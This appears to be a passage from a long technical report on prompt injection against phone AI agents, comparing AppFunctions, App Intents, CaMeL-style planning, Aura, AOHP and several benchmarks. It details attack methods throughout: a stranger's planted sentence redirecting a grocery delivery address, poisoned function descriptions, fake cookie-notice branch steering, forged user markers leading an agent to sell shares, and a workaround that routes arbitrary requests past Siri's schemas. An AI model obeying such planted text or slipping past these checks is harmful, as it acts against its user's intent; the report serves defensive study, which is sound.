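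Siri also works from the lock screen, and each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can tighten this rule, but an app that loosens it will not build with Apple's tools. For actions outside the schemas, developers set the rule themselves. NowSecure warns that a configuration mistake may expose sensitive functions. The rule guards against someone who picks up a locked phone, but it does little against planted text, because a user who sends an agent to read her messages has usually unlocked the phone already.

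### The grocery order with two functions

Suppose the grocery app on Android declares two functions. One takes a product and a quantity and adds them to the cart. The other takes a line of text and makes it the new delivery address. The agent reads the dinner thread through a function in the messaging app, and the model follows the planted instruction as before.

If the developer has declared only the first function and the agent has no other way into the app, the attack fails. The model can still output a request to change the address, but no function can carry it out.

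If the agent may call both functions freely, the attack succeeds just as it did through the screen. Gemini is a genuine caller with the right permission, the user has allowed it to use the grocery app, the function is enabled, and the attacker's address is valid. None of the checks that utzcoz describes requires the user to confirm an individual call.

The developer can also offer the second function but require the user to approve its action separately. The function could open the app's address page with the new address filled in and save nothing until the user taps a button. The attack then fails unless the user approves the stranger's address. Apple enforces something similar for messages. An app that lets Siri send a message must also let Siri prepare a draft, partly because some messages need confirmation, and the app won't build without the draft function.

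It might be better to change the argument's type so that the address function accepts only addresses the user has already saved. The agent could then send dinner to "my mom's house" but not to a stranger's, and the most an attacker could do with this function is send an order to the wrong saved address. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, on Android Developers, similarly recommends that app developers give a model a tool that finds one contact by name and withhold the full contact list.

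### Instructions in the results

In all of these versions, the model still follows the attacker's instructions. The functions only limit what it can do afterwards, and they can also deliver the attacker's text. In Google's recipe example, the search function returns summaries of emails, and anybody can send the user an email. Apple lists tool results as a place where instructions may be hidden. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on Android agents, plants text in both app content and tool results.

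Android can identify the caller, but that doesn't help with this. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, point out that a message copied from an advertisement and one the user supplied reach the receiving app under the same caller identity. Gemini is the caller in both cases, and the app can't tell whose words Gemini has passed along.

One defense is to tell the model which text to distrust. Google advises developers to mark outside data as untrusted, and Apple recommends "spotlighting", which means putting special markers around such text. Apple concedes that this gives only probabilistic protection, because an attacker can write text that counteracts the markers. It calls the problem an active research area and advises developers to start with defenses that don't depend on the model.

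Another response is for the operating system to supply the missing information. Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps an agent had read from, and to withhold any function call with side effects if any of those apps was untrusted. They tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and an experimental chat app that held its messages in memory. The agent read other apps through the accessibility interface and acted through AppFunctions. The monitor blocked every attack call that the agent attempted. It also withheld harmless messages that the agent tried to send after reading untrusted content, and it still treated the agent as exposed during a later task that involved no such content. In the dinner example, a monitor like this would stop both the changed address and the tomatoes if it classed the messaging app as untrusted.

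Developers can also have their functions return less text. A stock check can return just a number, which can't carry an instruction. This works for much of what a grocery app returns, but not for the dinner thread or Lisa's email, because the user has asked the agent to read prose that somebody else wrote.

### Valid calls that serve the attacker

According to Apple's talk, planted text can make the agent choose the wrong action (action poisoning) or put the wrong values into the right action (data poisoning). In Apple's example of data poisoning, the user wants to message her mother, but the attacker has the message sent to himself. Leaving out a dangerous function protects well against action poisoning but does nothing about data poisoning, because the attacker uses a function that the task requires. For example, the seller whose product description persuades the agent to buy his tomatoes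 needs only the function for adding items.

Narrower argument types give more protection. In Google's examples, the shopping-list function accepts any list of text strings, and a music app's playlist function takes a query in ordinary language. Android can confirm that such an argument is text, but this check doesn't exclude text written by an attacker.

Apple uses a timer to show how a free-text argument can make an action dangerous even when it seems too harmless to need the user's confirmation. The model writes the timer's optional label, so a planted instruction could make it copy further instructions there. When the user later asks Siri to list her timers, those instructions enter a new conversation that had been clean. For this reason, whether Siri asks for confirmation depends on the state of the phone as well as the action. Apple's remark that some actions are dangerous "in a poisoned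 context" suggests that this state includes whether the model has been reading untrusted content.

Supporters of declared functions reply that these functions limit the damage an attack can do, and that developers can tighten the limit. The grocery app can refuse an order for 400 tins, cap what an agent may spend in a day, or require the user to complete the last step of the purchase. If agents operate the app through its screen instead, it can't apply such rules to them alone. This argument seems right, although the approach requires a lot of work from every developer. NowSecure notes that an app still controls which actions it exposes but no longer controls when Siri selects them. It is therefore safest for developers to assume that an attacker may be able to trigger any exposed function at any time, with any argument that the type allows.

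### Misleading descriptions

A model chooses functions by reading descriptions that app developers wrote, and on Android some of those developers may be hostile. A malicious recipe app could describe its function as the proper first step in any grocery order and ask for the user's address as an argument. The agent would then send the address in a correctly typed call. Google also lets developers supply app-wide guidance on how an agent should combine functions. A developer could use this guidance to explain that a search must come before a purchase, or to give the model malicious instructions.

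Google publishes a "skill", a set of written directions that helps coding agents build and test AppFunctions. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit, *appfunctions* (2026), part of the skill directs the agent to treat function descriptions as mandatory instructions, with no filtering beforehand, so a malicious app could influence the agent. Gen Agent Trust Hub nevertheless rated the skill safe. Developers use the skill with a connected phone or an emulator, so the finding doesn't establish that Gemini reads descriptions the same way.

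Google and Apple each offer partial protection against dishonest apps. To reach Gemini, a developer must register the app with Google and submit it, and only named testers can use its functions until Google's platform lists it as published. This should keep out an app installed from an unknown website, as long as Gemini ignores functions from unpublished apps. Apple's schemas go further because Apple defines in advance what actions such as sending a message or creating a note mean, which leaves developers less room to mislead Siri. But a schema doesn't guarantee that an app's code does only what the schema describes. A notes app can adopt the schema for creating notes and also upload every note to its developer. It could do the same with notes typed by hand, but an agent may also bring it material from the user's other apps.

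### How many apps have declared functions

By late 2026, the most damaging objection was that few apps had declared any functions that an agent could use. In February, McCullough reported that Gemini could use AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several makers, and for finding pictures in Samsung Gallery on the Galaxy S26. According to 9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like ‘AppFunctions’ that let Gemini use Android apps*, the calendar, notes and task functions covered only Google's own apps and phone makers' default apps.

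Outside developers have had only limited access to the integration with Gemini. In May, it was in a private preview with trusted testers, according to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* (2026). By the end of November, developers could apply to join a preview program, but only testers could use a new app's functions until the app was published. The documentation doesn't say how many apps participate, but these restrictions suggest the number is small. Google's list for screen automation, meanwhile, had grown to 114 apps by mid-November.

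Apple has published thirteen areas for Siri but likewise no count of the apps in them. Eight more areas, including web browsers, spreadsheets and word processors, work only in the Shortcuts app. Developers whose apps fit none of the areas have complained in Apple's forum. In the thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah asked what would happen to actions such as adding a tag to a contact. Another developer replied that even the hiking app in Apple's sample code matches none of the areas, so its user can't ask Siri to compare trails. A participant who followed Apple's question-and-answer session reported that Siri can find content outside the schemas but can act only within them.

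Apps can still offer other actions through spoken phrases set by their developers. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri now recognizes variations on these phrases, but a developer replied that in practice the wording still had to be exact.

The participant who reported on Apple's session also proposed a way around the limit, which he had not tested. An app could include its own agent and present it to Siri as a contact that Siri can message. Siri would then make a well-typed call to a message-sending function, but the text of the message could request anything the app's agent can do. If developers adopt this widely, schemas will provide much less protection.

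The system of declared functions is new, and its coverage may grow. Google's skill for coding agents suggests which features of an app to expose and writes much of the code. Developers also have a commercial reason to take part, because companies whose apps Siri can't use may lose contact with their customers, as NowSecure warns. But Android Developers' *AEP guideline* still makes AppFunctions optional for apps in Google's Early Access Program, and a company may decline to declare functions if it would rather have customers see the company's own screens and advertisements.

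For now, Google offers screen automation for apps that haven't changed their code. This makes Gemini more useful but weakens the security argument, because the protection in the grocery example depended on the agent having no other way into the app. Utzcoz found no connection in Android's code between AppFunctions and Computer Control, so leaving out the address function doesn't by itself make Android block the agent from the address form. The omission could even cause Gemini to use the screen, since it does so when it can't do something through a direct connection.

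## Making the operating system check every step an agent takes

Android has no single place where it checks both an agent's function calls and its taps. Some researchers want the operating system to provide one. A single component would check every action an agent attempted, by any route, against a set of rules and then allow or refuse it.

The argument for having the operating system check every step assumes that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. If the model also decides what it may do, deceiving it once is enough to get past its limits. A separate component that applies fixed rules and never takes instructions from the content an agent reads can't be manipulated through that content. Android's kernel already guards the app sandbox this way. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. It must check every access, and programs must be unable to tamper with it or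 bypass it.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare agents in general to operating systems. The language model corresponds to the untrusted user, the software that runs the model to the kernel, and the agent's tools to system calls. They examined four open-source agents of the same type as OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent that people run on their own machines. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context and controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. The agents' security guidance consisted partly of text files that the model reads, so text that arrives later can override it. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques would mitigate many of these weaknesses, although some of the agents' capabilities remain insecure by design.

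Adding a second model as a guard doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guard can also be attacked. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers optimized inputs to get past machine-learning detectors, and other work in which an injection also compromised the defending model.

The check is also safer when it runs outside the agent's process. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the team that examined Doubao, gives Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as an example of a check that runs inside it. The toolkit checks an agent's tool calls against policies, but a compromised agent could alter the policies or skip the check. An operating system can run the check where the agent can't tamper with it. It also has access to both the message thread and the grocery order, whereas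 each app has access only to its own part.

### Planning before reading

A kernel can't enforce a rule such as "do only what the user wanted" because it can't look up what the user wanted. Much of the research relies on the narrower rule that untrusted data may supply the details of a task but must not determine the next action. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shows how software can enforce this rule for agents that call tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and extends it.

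CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the dinner, the plan might fetch the message thread, extract a list of ingredients, and call the grocery app's cart function once for each item. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. At the extraction step, it passes the thread to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value for the plan to use. The stranger's sentence about the delivery address may well influence that value, but the plan contains no step that changes an address, and the quarantined model can't add one.

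The attacker can still tamper with the values. For example, he could get the quarantined model to put ten jars of caviar on the shopping list. In an example plan from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him a message, so anyone who can post in the channel might redirect the message to himself. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

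Carrying labels along with data in this way is called taint tracking. CaMeLoT uses four levels, from most to least trusted: values the privileged model wrote into the plan, values from the user's request, output from external tools, and output from the quarantined model. When the program computes a value from others, the result takes the least trusted level among them. A message that combines the user's own words with one phrase from the thread is therefore untrusted as a whole.

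Policies can then treat each argument differently. One of CaMeLoT's example rules allows a money transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. A similar rule for groceries could accept a tainted product name but refuse a tainted delivery address, which is roughly what the user wants. A list of permitted channels gives coarser control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits any outgoing email, an injected prompt can leak data by getting the agent to write a plausible message.

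CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when the plan reaches that call. CaMeLoT also checks the plan before the first tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a program called a model checker to search every possible path through them for policy violations. If the model checker finds a violation, it returns the path that leads to it, and the privileged model revises the plan. CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans because it assumes that loops may repeat any number of times.

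The approach struggles when someone else's text legitimately determines what the agent should do. If a user says "Do what Anna asks in her last message", the privileged model has almost nothing to plan with. If the system shows it Anna's message, an attacker who has taken over her account can control the plan.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL also assumes that each tool has a clear meaning, such as sending a given text to a given person, but the effect of a tap depends on what the screen shows. Tapping the same spot may log the user in, delete her data or open a malicious site. The planner can't look at the screen to find out which, because the attacker's text may be there.

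*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. The planner writes a plan with branches for every situation it can foresee. When the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another model checks whether the description meets a condition in the plan, such as a cookie banner being visible, and answers yes or no. The interpreter follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer, so text on the screen can influence the answer but can't add an action.

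Such plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call tools directly. Roughly half of each plan was fallback code that didn't run on a given attempt.

The defense made the agent considerably less useful. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defense, and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. A phone agent that orders groceries can't usually try five times and keep the best result. Foerster and colleagues expect results to improve with better planning models, since the choice of planner mattered far more in their tests than the choice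 of vision model.

Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack on their own system, which they call branch steering. Nearly every plan for a website includes a step that closes cookie notices. They placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, the vision model located it, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and asking a second model to confirm didn't reliably stop it either. They had left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click at a pair of coordinates gives a policy nothing meaningful to check. An operating system can enforce rules on actions much more easily if the agent calls declared functions.

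### Rules about where data has been

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts the paths information may take. It applies mandatory access control to agents, as SELinux does to Android apps. Each agent, tool and database has fixed security labels. While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of which sources have supplied information and which tools the agent then calls. When a path in the graph matches a rule, SEAgent blocks the call, asks the user or allows it.

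Their attack examples include a smart home where guests can leave messages but mustn't be able to open the front door. Under a scheme like SEAgent's, a rule could forbid any path from a guest's message to the lock, however the message is worded.

In Ji and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo and another public benchmark of injection attacks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. But they assume that all tools come from a trusted developer kit. On a phone, hostile developers can write tools too, and the developer of a recipe app would break this assumption by lying about what the app's function does.

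They also acknowledge a more basic difficulty. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for what the user asked, but usually nobody knows this minimum in advance, so the labels substitute for it. In the dinner example, the system has to allow the path from the message thread to the cart and block the path from the thread to the address form. It can do this only if changing the address is a distinct operation with its own label.

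### Aura: an agent for each app and a kernel between them

In February 2026, Zou and colleagues published Aura, a phone operating system design that combines several of these ideas. It divides the agent's work among several programs instead of letting a single agent see and press everything.

The system agent interacts with the user, works out what she wants, breaks this into steps and assigns each step to another program. It cannot operate third-party apps. Each app supplies an app agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs for its step. Some app agents are simple tools, such as a calculator or a booking function, while others contain a model and reason through several steps of their own.

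All messages among these agents go through the Agent Kernel, a privileged part of the operating system that runs in a protected area of the phone's hardware. The phone verifies the kernel's code each time it starts. If the check fails, the kernel doesn't load, and no agent on the phone can work.

The kernel first establishes which agent is making a request. Each agent has an Agent Identity Card, signed by a registry that phone makers and operating-system vendors run. The card links the developer, the app and the user's account, and it lists everything the agent may ever request, including the internet domains it may contact. The registry would refuse to sign a card for a calculator app that requested camera access. The card would also let an agent prove its identity to an app, which it currently cannot do.

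Next, the kernel filters what the agents read. App agents sign the information they return, so the kernel can confirm that a list of search results came from the shopping app. The kernel uses fixed patterns and a small language model to look for personal data, and asks the user before sending any to a model in the cloud. It puts markers around everything from outside, and the system agent has standing instructions to treat marked text only as data. The kernel also rejects input that contains phrases from a list of known attacks, and can consult another cloud model for sensitive operations.

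The agents' memory records where each item came from. Input from the user and the system agent's own state count as verified, while web pages, content from third-party apps and the clipboard count as tainted. The label stays with the item in long-term storage, and anything the agent derives from a tainted item is tainted too. The agent can't use a tainted value in a high-impact action until the user removes the label by approving the value on a confirmation card.

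The system agent must also justify each new step by comparing it with the original request and the steps so far. This comparison should reveal when a plan to book a train ticket starts moving toward installing an app.

The last check comes when an agent attempts a high-impact operation, which Aura calls a critical node. Aura keeps a register of these operations, which include payments, changes to stored data, access to contacts or location, installing software, and sending anything over the network. Any such call pauses the agent. The kernel checks the permissions on the identity card, the source labels and, for network traffic, the list of allowed domains. A model called the Runtime Alignment Validator then compares the action with the user's request and the history of the task, and either lets the action proceed or asks the user. The kernel keeps an encrypted record on the phone of the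 instructions, plans, results and sensitive operations, which would give the user more information than a list of the apps her agent had opened.

### The dinner order in Aura

The user asks for the ingredients, and the system agent requests the thread from the messaging app's agent. The signature is valid because the genuine messaging app supplied the text, including the stranger's sentence. That sentence, a polite request to use a different address, probably matches nothing on the list of attack phrases. The kernel puts its markers around the thread and labels all of it as tainted.

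The system agent's model now reads the thread. The markers, like Apple's spotlighting, work only if the model follows them, so Zou and colleagues go too far when they write that the markers ensure planted text cannot change what the agent does. Suppose the model follows the stranger's instructions and tells the grocery app's agent to change the address. The grocery agent's card permits this, and the request goes to the grocery company's own server, which is on the list of allowed domains.

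The source label stops the attack. It shows that the address came from the thread, and the change requires network traffic, so the kernel holds the request and shows the user a confirmation card. This check does not depend on the model's judgment, as advocates of enforcement outside the model promised.

But the tomatoes also came from the thread, and the grocery app has to send them to the same server. Aura's rule, if applied literally, would interrupt the user for the tomatoes too. If she has to approve a dozen ingredients, she may approve the address along with them. Separate rules for each argument, like CaMeLoT's, would avoid this, but someone would have to write them for every app.

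The validator could also catch the address, since it has nothing to do with filling a cart. Unlike Chrome's critic, however, the validator receives the task history, which may include the attacker's text. In one published test, the user asked the agent to forward a memo, and the validator stopped the agent because the memo included an instruction not to share the passcode in it. That was the right outcome, but the test shows that wording in a document can affect the validator's decision. An attacker might write that the user has already approved the new address.

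Aura also has an optional faster mode. Once an operation of a given type has passed the full check, the kernel lets later ones of that type proceed immediately while the validator reviews them in the background. If the review finds a problem, the kernel withdraws the shortcut and alerts the user, but the address would already have changed by then.

The seller who plants text in a product description could also target the grocery app's agent. That agent may have its own model, which reads the description inside the app's sandbox, where neither the kernel nor the system agent has access to it. Zou and colleagues call this problem contextual blindness. They want each app developer to add similar filters and rules inside the app agent. The kernel would still intercept the resulting network request, but would have to check it without the context that prompted it.

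### AOHP: hiding private values from the agent

AOHP, the Android Open Harness Project, builds more on existing software, modifying Android's open-source code and still running existing Android apps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) released it in June and describe it in *AOHP*. An agent can call an app's functions where the app has them, use commands, read a structured description of the screen, or fall back on the screen itself.

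AOHP's security design focuses on private data. Before a page, file, notification or function result reaches the agent, AOHP replaces sensitive values with placeholders. For example, the agent can see that a field contains a payment card, along with an identifier, but never the card number, which stays in a vault that only trusted parts of the system can open. App developers can mark sensitive fields, and AOHP applies cautious detection rules where they haven't.

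To use a hidden value, the agent sends the vault's executor a request containing the placeholder. The executor checks the policy, asks the user when necessary, and carries out the operation inside the trusted environment. It can format, compare or combine values, and if the result is still sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder. When a form needs the value, the executor fills in the field itself.

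Taint tracking then attaches a label to the private value, and the label follows it as apps and tools copy, transform or combine it. AOHP checks the label when data leaves the trusted components, which happens when an app displays, stores, submits or transmits it. If the user has to approve, the request can include the data's source, purpose and destination. Zhao and colleagues build on TaintDroid, an earlier research system that tracked private data through Android apps.

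Aura labels data that an attacker may have written and limits what it can influence, while AOHP labels data that the user wants to keep private and limits where it can go. CaMeL does both by recording each value's source and permitted readers. AOHP's labels make it strongest against theft. If the planted message told the agent to send the user's card number to a stranger, even a completely deceived agent would have only a placeholder to send, and AOHP would check any attempt to exchange it for the number.

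The stranger in the dinner thread, however, supplies the address himself rather than trying to steal a secret. AOHP may detect that it is an address and replace it with a placeholder. The executor would then have to approve its use in the grocery app, and the user might see that it came from the group chat. If he names a parcel locker, the detection rules may treat it as ordinary text, and the defense then depends on whether AOHP classifies changing an address as an action that needs consent. Zhao and colleagues' examples of such actions are purchases, money transfers and sharing sensitive files. The user would probably be asked to confirm the purchase, but AOHP's protection of private data would not have helped stop the altered order.

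### What the tests measured

Each team evaluated its own system. Zou and colleagues chose 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a public benchmark for phone agents, and ran them on Aura and on two versions of Doubao. Thirty-five were low-risk, such as setting an alarm, and measured how often the agent finished them. The other 45 were high-risk, and the agent failed if it carried out a harmful instruction. Only ten of the high-risk tasks involved indirect prompt injection, while the other 35 tested ethics, offensive content, private information and bias.

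| System | Low-risk tasks completed | Harmful instructions carried out, all high-risk tasks | Harmful instructions carried out, injection tasks | Average time per low-risk task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 0 of 10 | 441 seconds |
| Doubao, pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 0 of 10 | 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | Not reported separately | 69 seconds |

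The paper's abstract gives Doubao's attack success rate as about 40%, which matches these results, but its introduction gives it as over 50%. The higher figure would fit the 35 general safety tasks alone, where the two versions failed on 54% and 51%.

The fourth column matters most for prompt injection. Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten injection attacks, so Aura's entire advantage comes from the other tasks. In many of those, the user asks for something harmful, such as completing a memo that describes making an illegal chemical or commenting on a post that contains hate speech. Refusing such requests is useful, but it's a different skill from ignoring a stranger's instructions. Ten attacks are also too few to establish much, because an agent that fell for one attack in five would still have about one chance in nine of resisting all ten.

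Zou and colleagues suspect that Doubao's perfect score comes from fixes for known attack patterns. As evidence, they cite the memo about the chemical, which they present as a subtler injection. Doubao completed the memo, while Aura refused. But the user had asked for the memo to be completed, so the case is only partly about injection.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Doubao is a commercial product that works through the screen, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with Gemini 3 Flash as its model and mock functions in place of real apps. Aura's speed and much of its reliability probably come from calling functions directly, as Zou and colleagues argue. To measure what the kernel contributes, they would need to run the same model and mock functions without the kernel, and they report no such test.

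Aura failed twice on the low-risk tasks. In one case, the system agent repeated the same call until it ran out of time. In the other, the validator classified a harmless action as high-risk and blocked it.

Zhao and colleagues compared AOHP with standard Android, using OpenClaw as the agent on both. They wrote 30 tasks involving real apps and gave partial credit for incomplete ones. The average completion rate was 54.44% on standard Android and 75.56% on AOHP, and the number of fully completed tasks rose from 13 to 20. On the 11 tasks that the agent completed on both systems, AOHP cut the model's token use by 51.55% and completion time by 44.21%.

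This comparison is cleaner than Aura's because it keeps the agent the same. But the tasks target abilities that AOHP was built to add. For example, five of them require the agent to catch a notification, and AOHP stores notifications that would otherwise disappear before the agent could read them. The results show that AOHP's interfaces help an agent with such tasks, but the comparison doesn't test AOHP's security.

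The security evidence consists of five checks on a payment app that the team built with every sensitive field annotated. AOHP passed all five. It showed the agent placeholders where it should have, left ordinary buttons alone, asked for consent before payments, refused requests outside its policy, and removed sensitive details from notifications. These checks test whether the mechanisms work as designed. Zhao and colleagues report no trials with planted text meant to misdirect the agent, and no measurement of how well the detection rules perform in apps without annotations.

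Some of their ordinary tasks also show why an agent can't always keep untrusted data out of its decisions. In one, a colleague texts a proposed meeting time, and the agent has to check the calendar, then either accept and schedule the meeting or decline. In another, the agent waits for a bank's login code and copies it into a note. Users could reasonably want both, but an attacker could want something very similar, and a rule strict enough to stop the attacker might well block the user's task too.

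### Models inside the checks

The argument for outside enforcement was that the component making the decisions takes no instructions from content. Aura achieves this only partly. Its signatures, permission limits, source labels and domain lists are fixed rules, but its markers rely on the system agent's model, and the same model, which the attacker may have misled, compares steps with the plan. The validator is another model. Without it, Aura's fixed rules couldn't distinguish a sensible network request from a foolish one, so the kernel would have to ask the user far more often or let more through.

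Zou and colleagues acknowledge much of this in *AgentKernel*, which describes a general operating system for agents with the same four areas of protection as Aura: identity, input, memory and action. They write that models make some of the system's security decisions, and that nobody has yet established how well those models withstand attack in this role. They reply that the other layers limit the damage when a model fails. They also make it a research priority to find out whether fixed rules might be good enough to replace the model that checks actions.

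They propose a firmer mechanism for those fixed rules than Aura had. The system works out which system calls a tool should need for the current step, then has the Linux kernel block any others made by that tool or by programs it starts. A malicious tool that passed the first check still couldn't open extra files or network connections. This would contain a dishonest recipe app better than checking its declared arguments would. It wouldn't help with the delivery address, because the hijacked order needs the same network access as an honest one.

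Zou and colleagues concede two further weaknesses. First, taint tracking works only if the system correctly separates text from different sources, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary. A grocery page, with its several authors, would be a hard case. Second, the checks protect the user only if the agent has no other way to reach models, tools and storage. On Android, an accessibility service can provide one. Even if a phone maker put Aura's kernel between its own assistant and every app, the user could still install another agent and give it access to the screen. Zou and colleagues leave closing such gaps to whoever deploys the system. They also say that thorough testing of security and speed is still to come.

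Adoption is a particular problem for Aura because every app has to supply an agent, register it and accept the kernel's supervision. Google and Apple ask less of developers who declare functions, and few apps have done even that. Zou and colleagues argue that app companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, because screen agents bypass an app's recommendations and advertisements, whereas under Aura the companies would keep control of their data and compete to carry out users' requests. That may persuade a grocery chain that wants orders from any source, but it is less likely to persuade a company that earns its money from people looking at its screens.

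AOHP avoids this dependence by supporting existing apps, but is less precise as a result. Its rules depend on accurate descriptions of what each function does and which data is sensitive, and most apps don't supply any. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future versions could infer some of these descriptions automatically, although a wrong inference would leave a gap in the protection. They also list as future work approval requests that people can understand and that don't constantly interrupt them.

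Zou and colleagues argue more broadly that the restrictions would let people give agents more to do. People now have to trust an agent to behave as intended. With checks the agent can't get around, they would need to trust only that the checks are correct, which engineers can examine in advance. The argument is sound where a fixed rule can express the limit, such as never sending a card number to an unknown domain. But whether an address belongs in an order depends on what the user meant, and both systems still rely on a model or the user to decide that.

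## Can the model tell the user's instructions from other text?

Whether a new address belongs in a grocery order depends on who asked for it. A person reading the dinner thread would see at once that a stranger wrote the sentence about the address. If an agent's model could reliably make the same distinction, it would ignore the sentence, and a screen agent with ordinary safeguards would be safe enough for most purposes. Developers would have much less reason to declare functions for security, and phone makers wouldn't need a kernel that checks every step. Supporters of those two approaches expect models to keep failing, and the case for both depends largely on how often they do.

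### Why the two are hard to separate

The user's request and the text on the screen share the model's context window. The model processes everything in it as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. It predicts likely next tokens one at a time until it has written out the agent's next action. Any token in the sequence can affect that action, and no rule inside the model makes it treat text from a messaging app only as information and not as instructions.

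Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs pasted whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean fix for language models, which have to process the meaning of a message to use it.

Developers mark where the user's request begins and ends, and models learn in training to give those markers weight. But an attacker can imitate the markers. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm et al., 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it only to check her latest text message. The message contains a passage made to look like a new request from her. The agent treats the passage as her request, opens a trading app and sells her shares. Software can remove false markers, but the attacker can still claim in ordinary words that the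 text comes from the user.

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it many tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding it for finishing the user's task anyway. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

Detectors, which are separate classifiers that screen incoming text, easily catch a passage that orders an AI to drop its previous task. But a detector strict enough to catch the politely worded sentence about the address would also interrupt many legitimate tasks.

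### The first benchmarks on phones

*MobileSafetyBench*, an early attempt to measure the problem on Android, first appeared in October 2024. Zou and colleagues took the tasks for their comparison of Aura and Doubao from it. The version that Lee and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 has 250 tasks in 13 apps, which agents carry out on emulated phones. Fifty of the tasks contain planted instructions, in places such as text messages and social media posts. The other 200 involve no attack, and half of them are low-risk and half high-risk. Sometimes the same request appears in both groups, such as sharing a photo that shows either nothing sensitive or the user's credit card. Programs check what the agent did and how the phone changed, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgment.

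The agent built on GPT-4o defended against 3 of the 50 injections, the one on Gemini 1.5 Pro against 8 and the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 15. Lee and colleagues call the planted instructions simple, and they had prompted the agents to consider safety before each step. They counted defenses, not completed attacks, so the GPT-4o agent may have completed fewer than 47. All three models are also old by now.

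Another of their findings may stay relevant longer. They extracted the risky content from some high-risk tasks and asked the models about it directly. GPT-4o detected the risk in 92% of cases but handled it properly in only 36% when operating the phone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 92% and 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no such gap. These tasks covered many kinds of risk, so the result isn't specific to injection. It suggests that a model can recognize a danger when asked about it and still overlook it while carrying out a task, which is an argument for giving the check to a separate model that does only that.

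In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what an outsider with no special access could do. Their benchmark, AgentHazard, alters only content that third parties can legitimately write, such as a post or a product description. They ran seven agents on 58 tasks in an emulator. With attack text written by people, the agents took the misleading action 28.8% of the time on average, and the highest rate in any setting was 73.3%. The actions were fairly mild, such as tapping the wrong thing, leaving the app or stopping early. Agents that could see the screen did their tasks better than those that only read its text, but were easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues also report that simple training on examples of attacks was not an effective defense.

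*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, October 2025) tested models on 110 cases. GPT-5 had a vulnerability rate of 16.4%, while every other model tested was between 40% and 56%. The rate excludes cases in which the agent failed through incompetence, so GPT-5's figure represents 12 full or partial successes for the attacker in 73 cases. The rate also combines different problems. In 75 of the 110 cases, a deceptive window or message popped up while the agent was working, which is partly a question of whether an agent can trust the display. In another 24, the user asked for something harmful.

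Chen and colleagues tried two ways of making the models more careful. Having the agent reflect on its own actions lowered the vulnerability rate from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for a chat version of GPT-5. Turning on explicit reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55.1% to 60%. More reasoning can help a model detect an attack, but it can also lead the model to justify carrying out the planted task.

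### Nine places to plant an instruction

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed comparison of entry points on a phone. It tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real Samsung phones connected through ADB. Both frameworks rely mainly on the accessibility ("a11y") tree and can add screenshots. The researchers ran each framework with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (35 billion).

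MobileRun has two modes. In direct mode, the model chooses an action directly from what it observes, while in reasoning mode a manager plans and an executor carries out the plan. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested each mode with and without screenshots. Mobile-Use divides the work among several specialized components, and they tested it only with screenshots.

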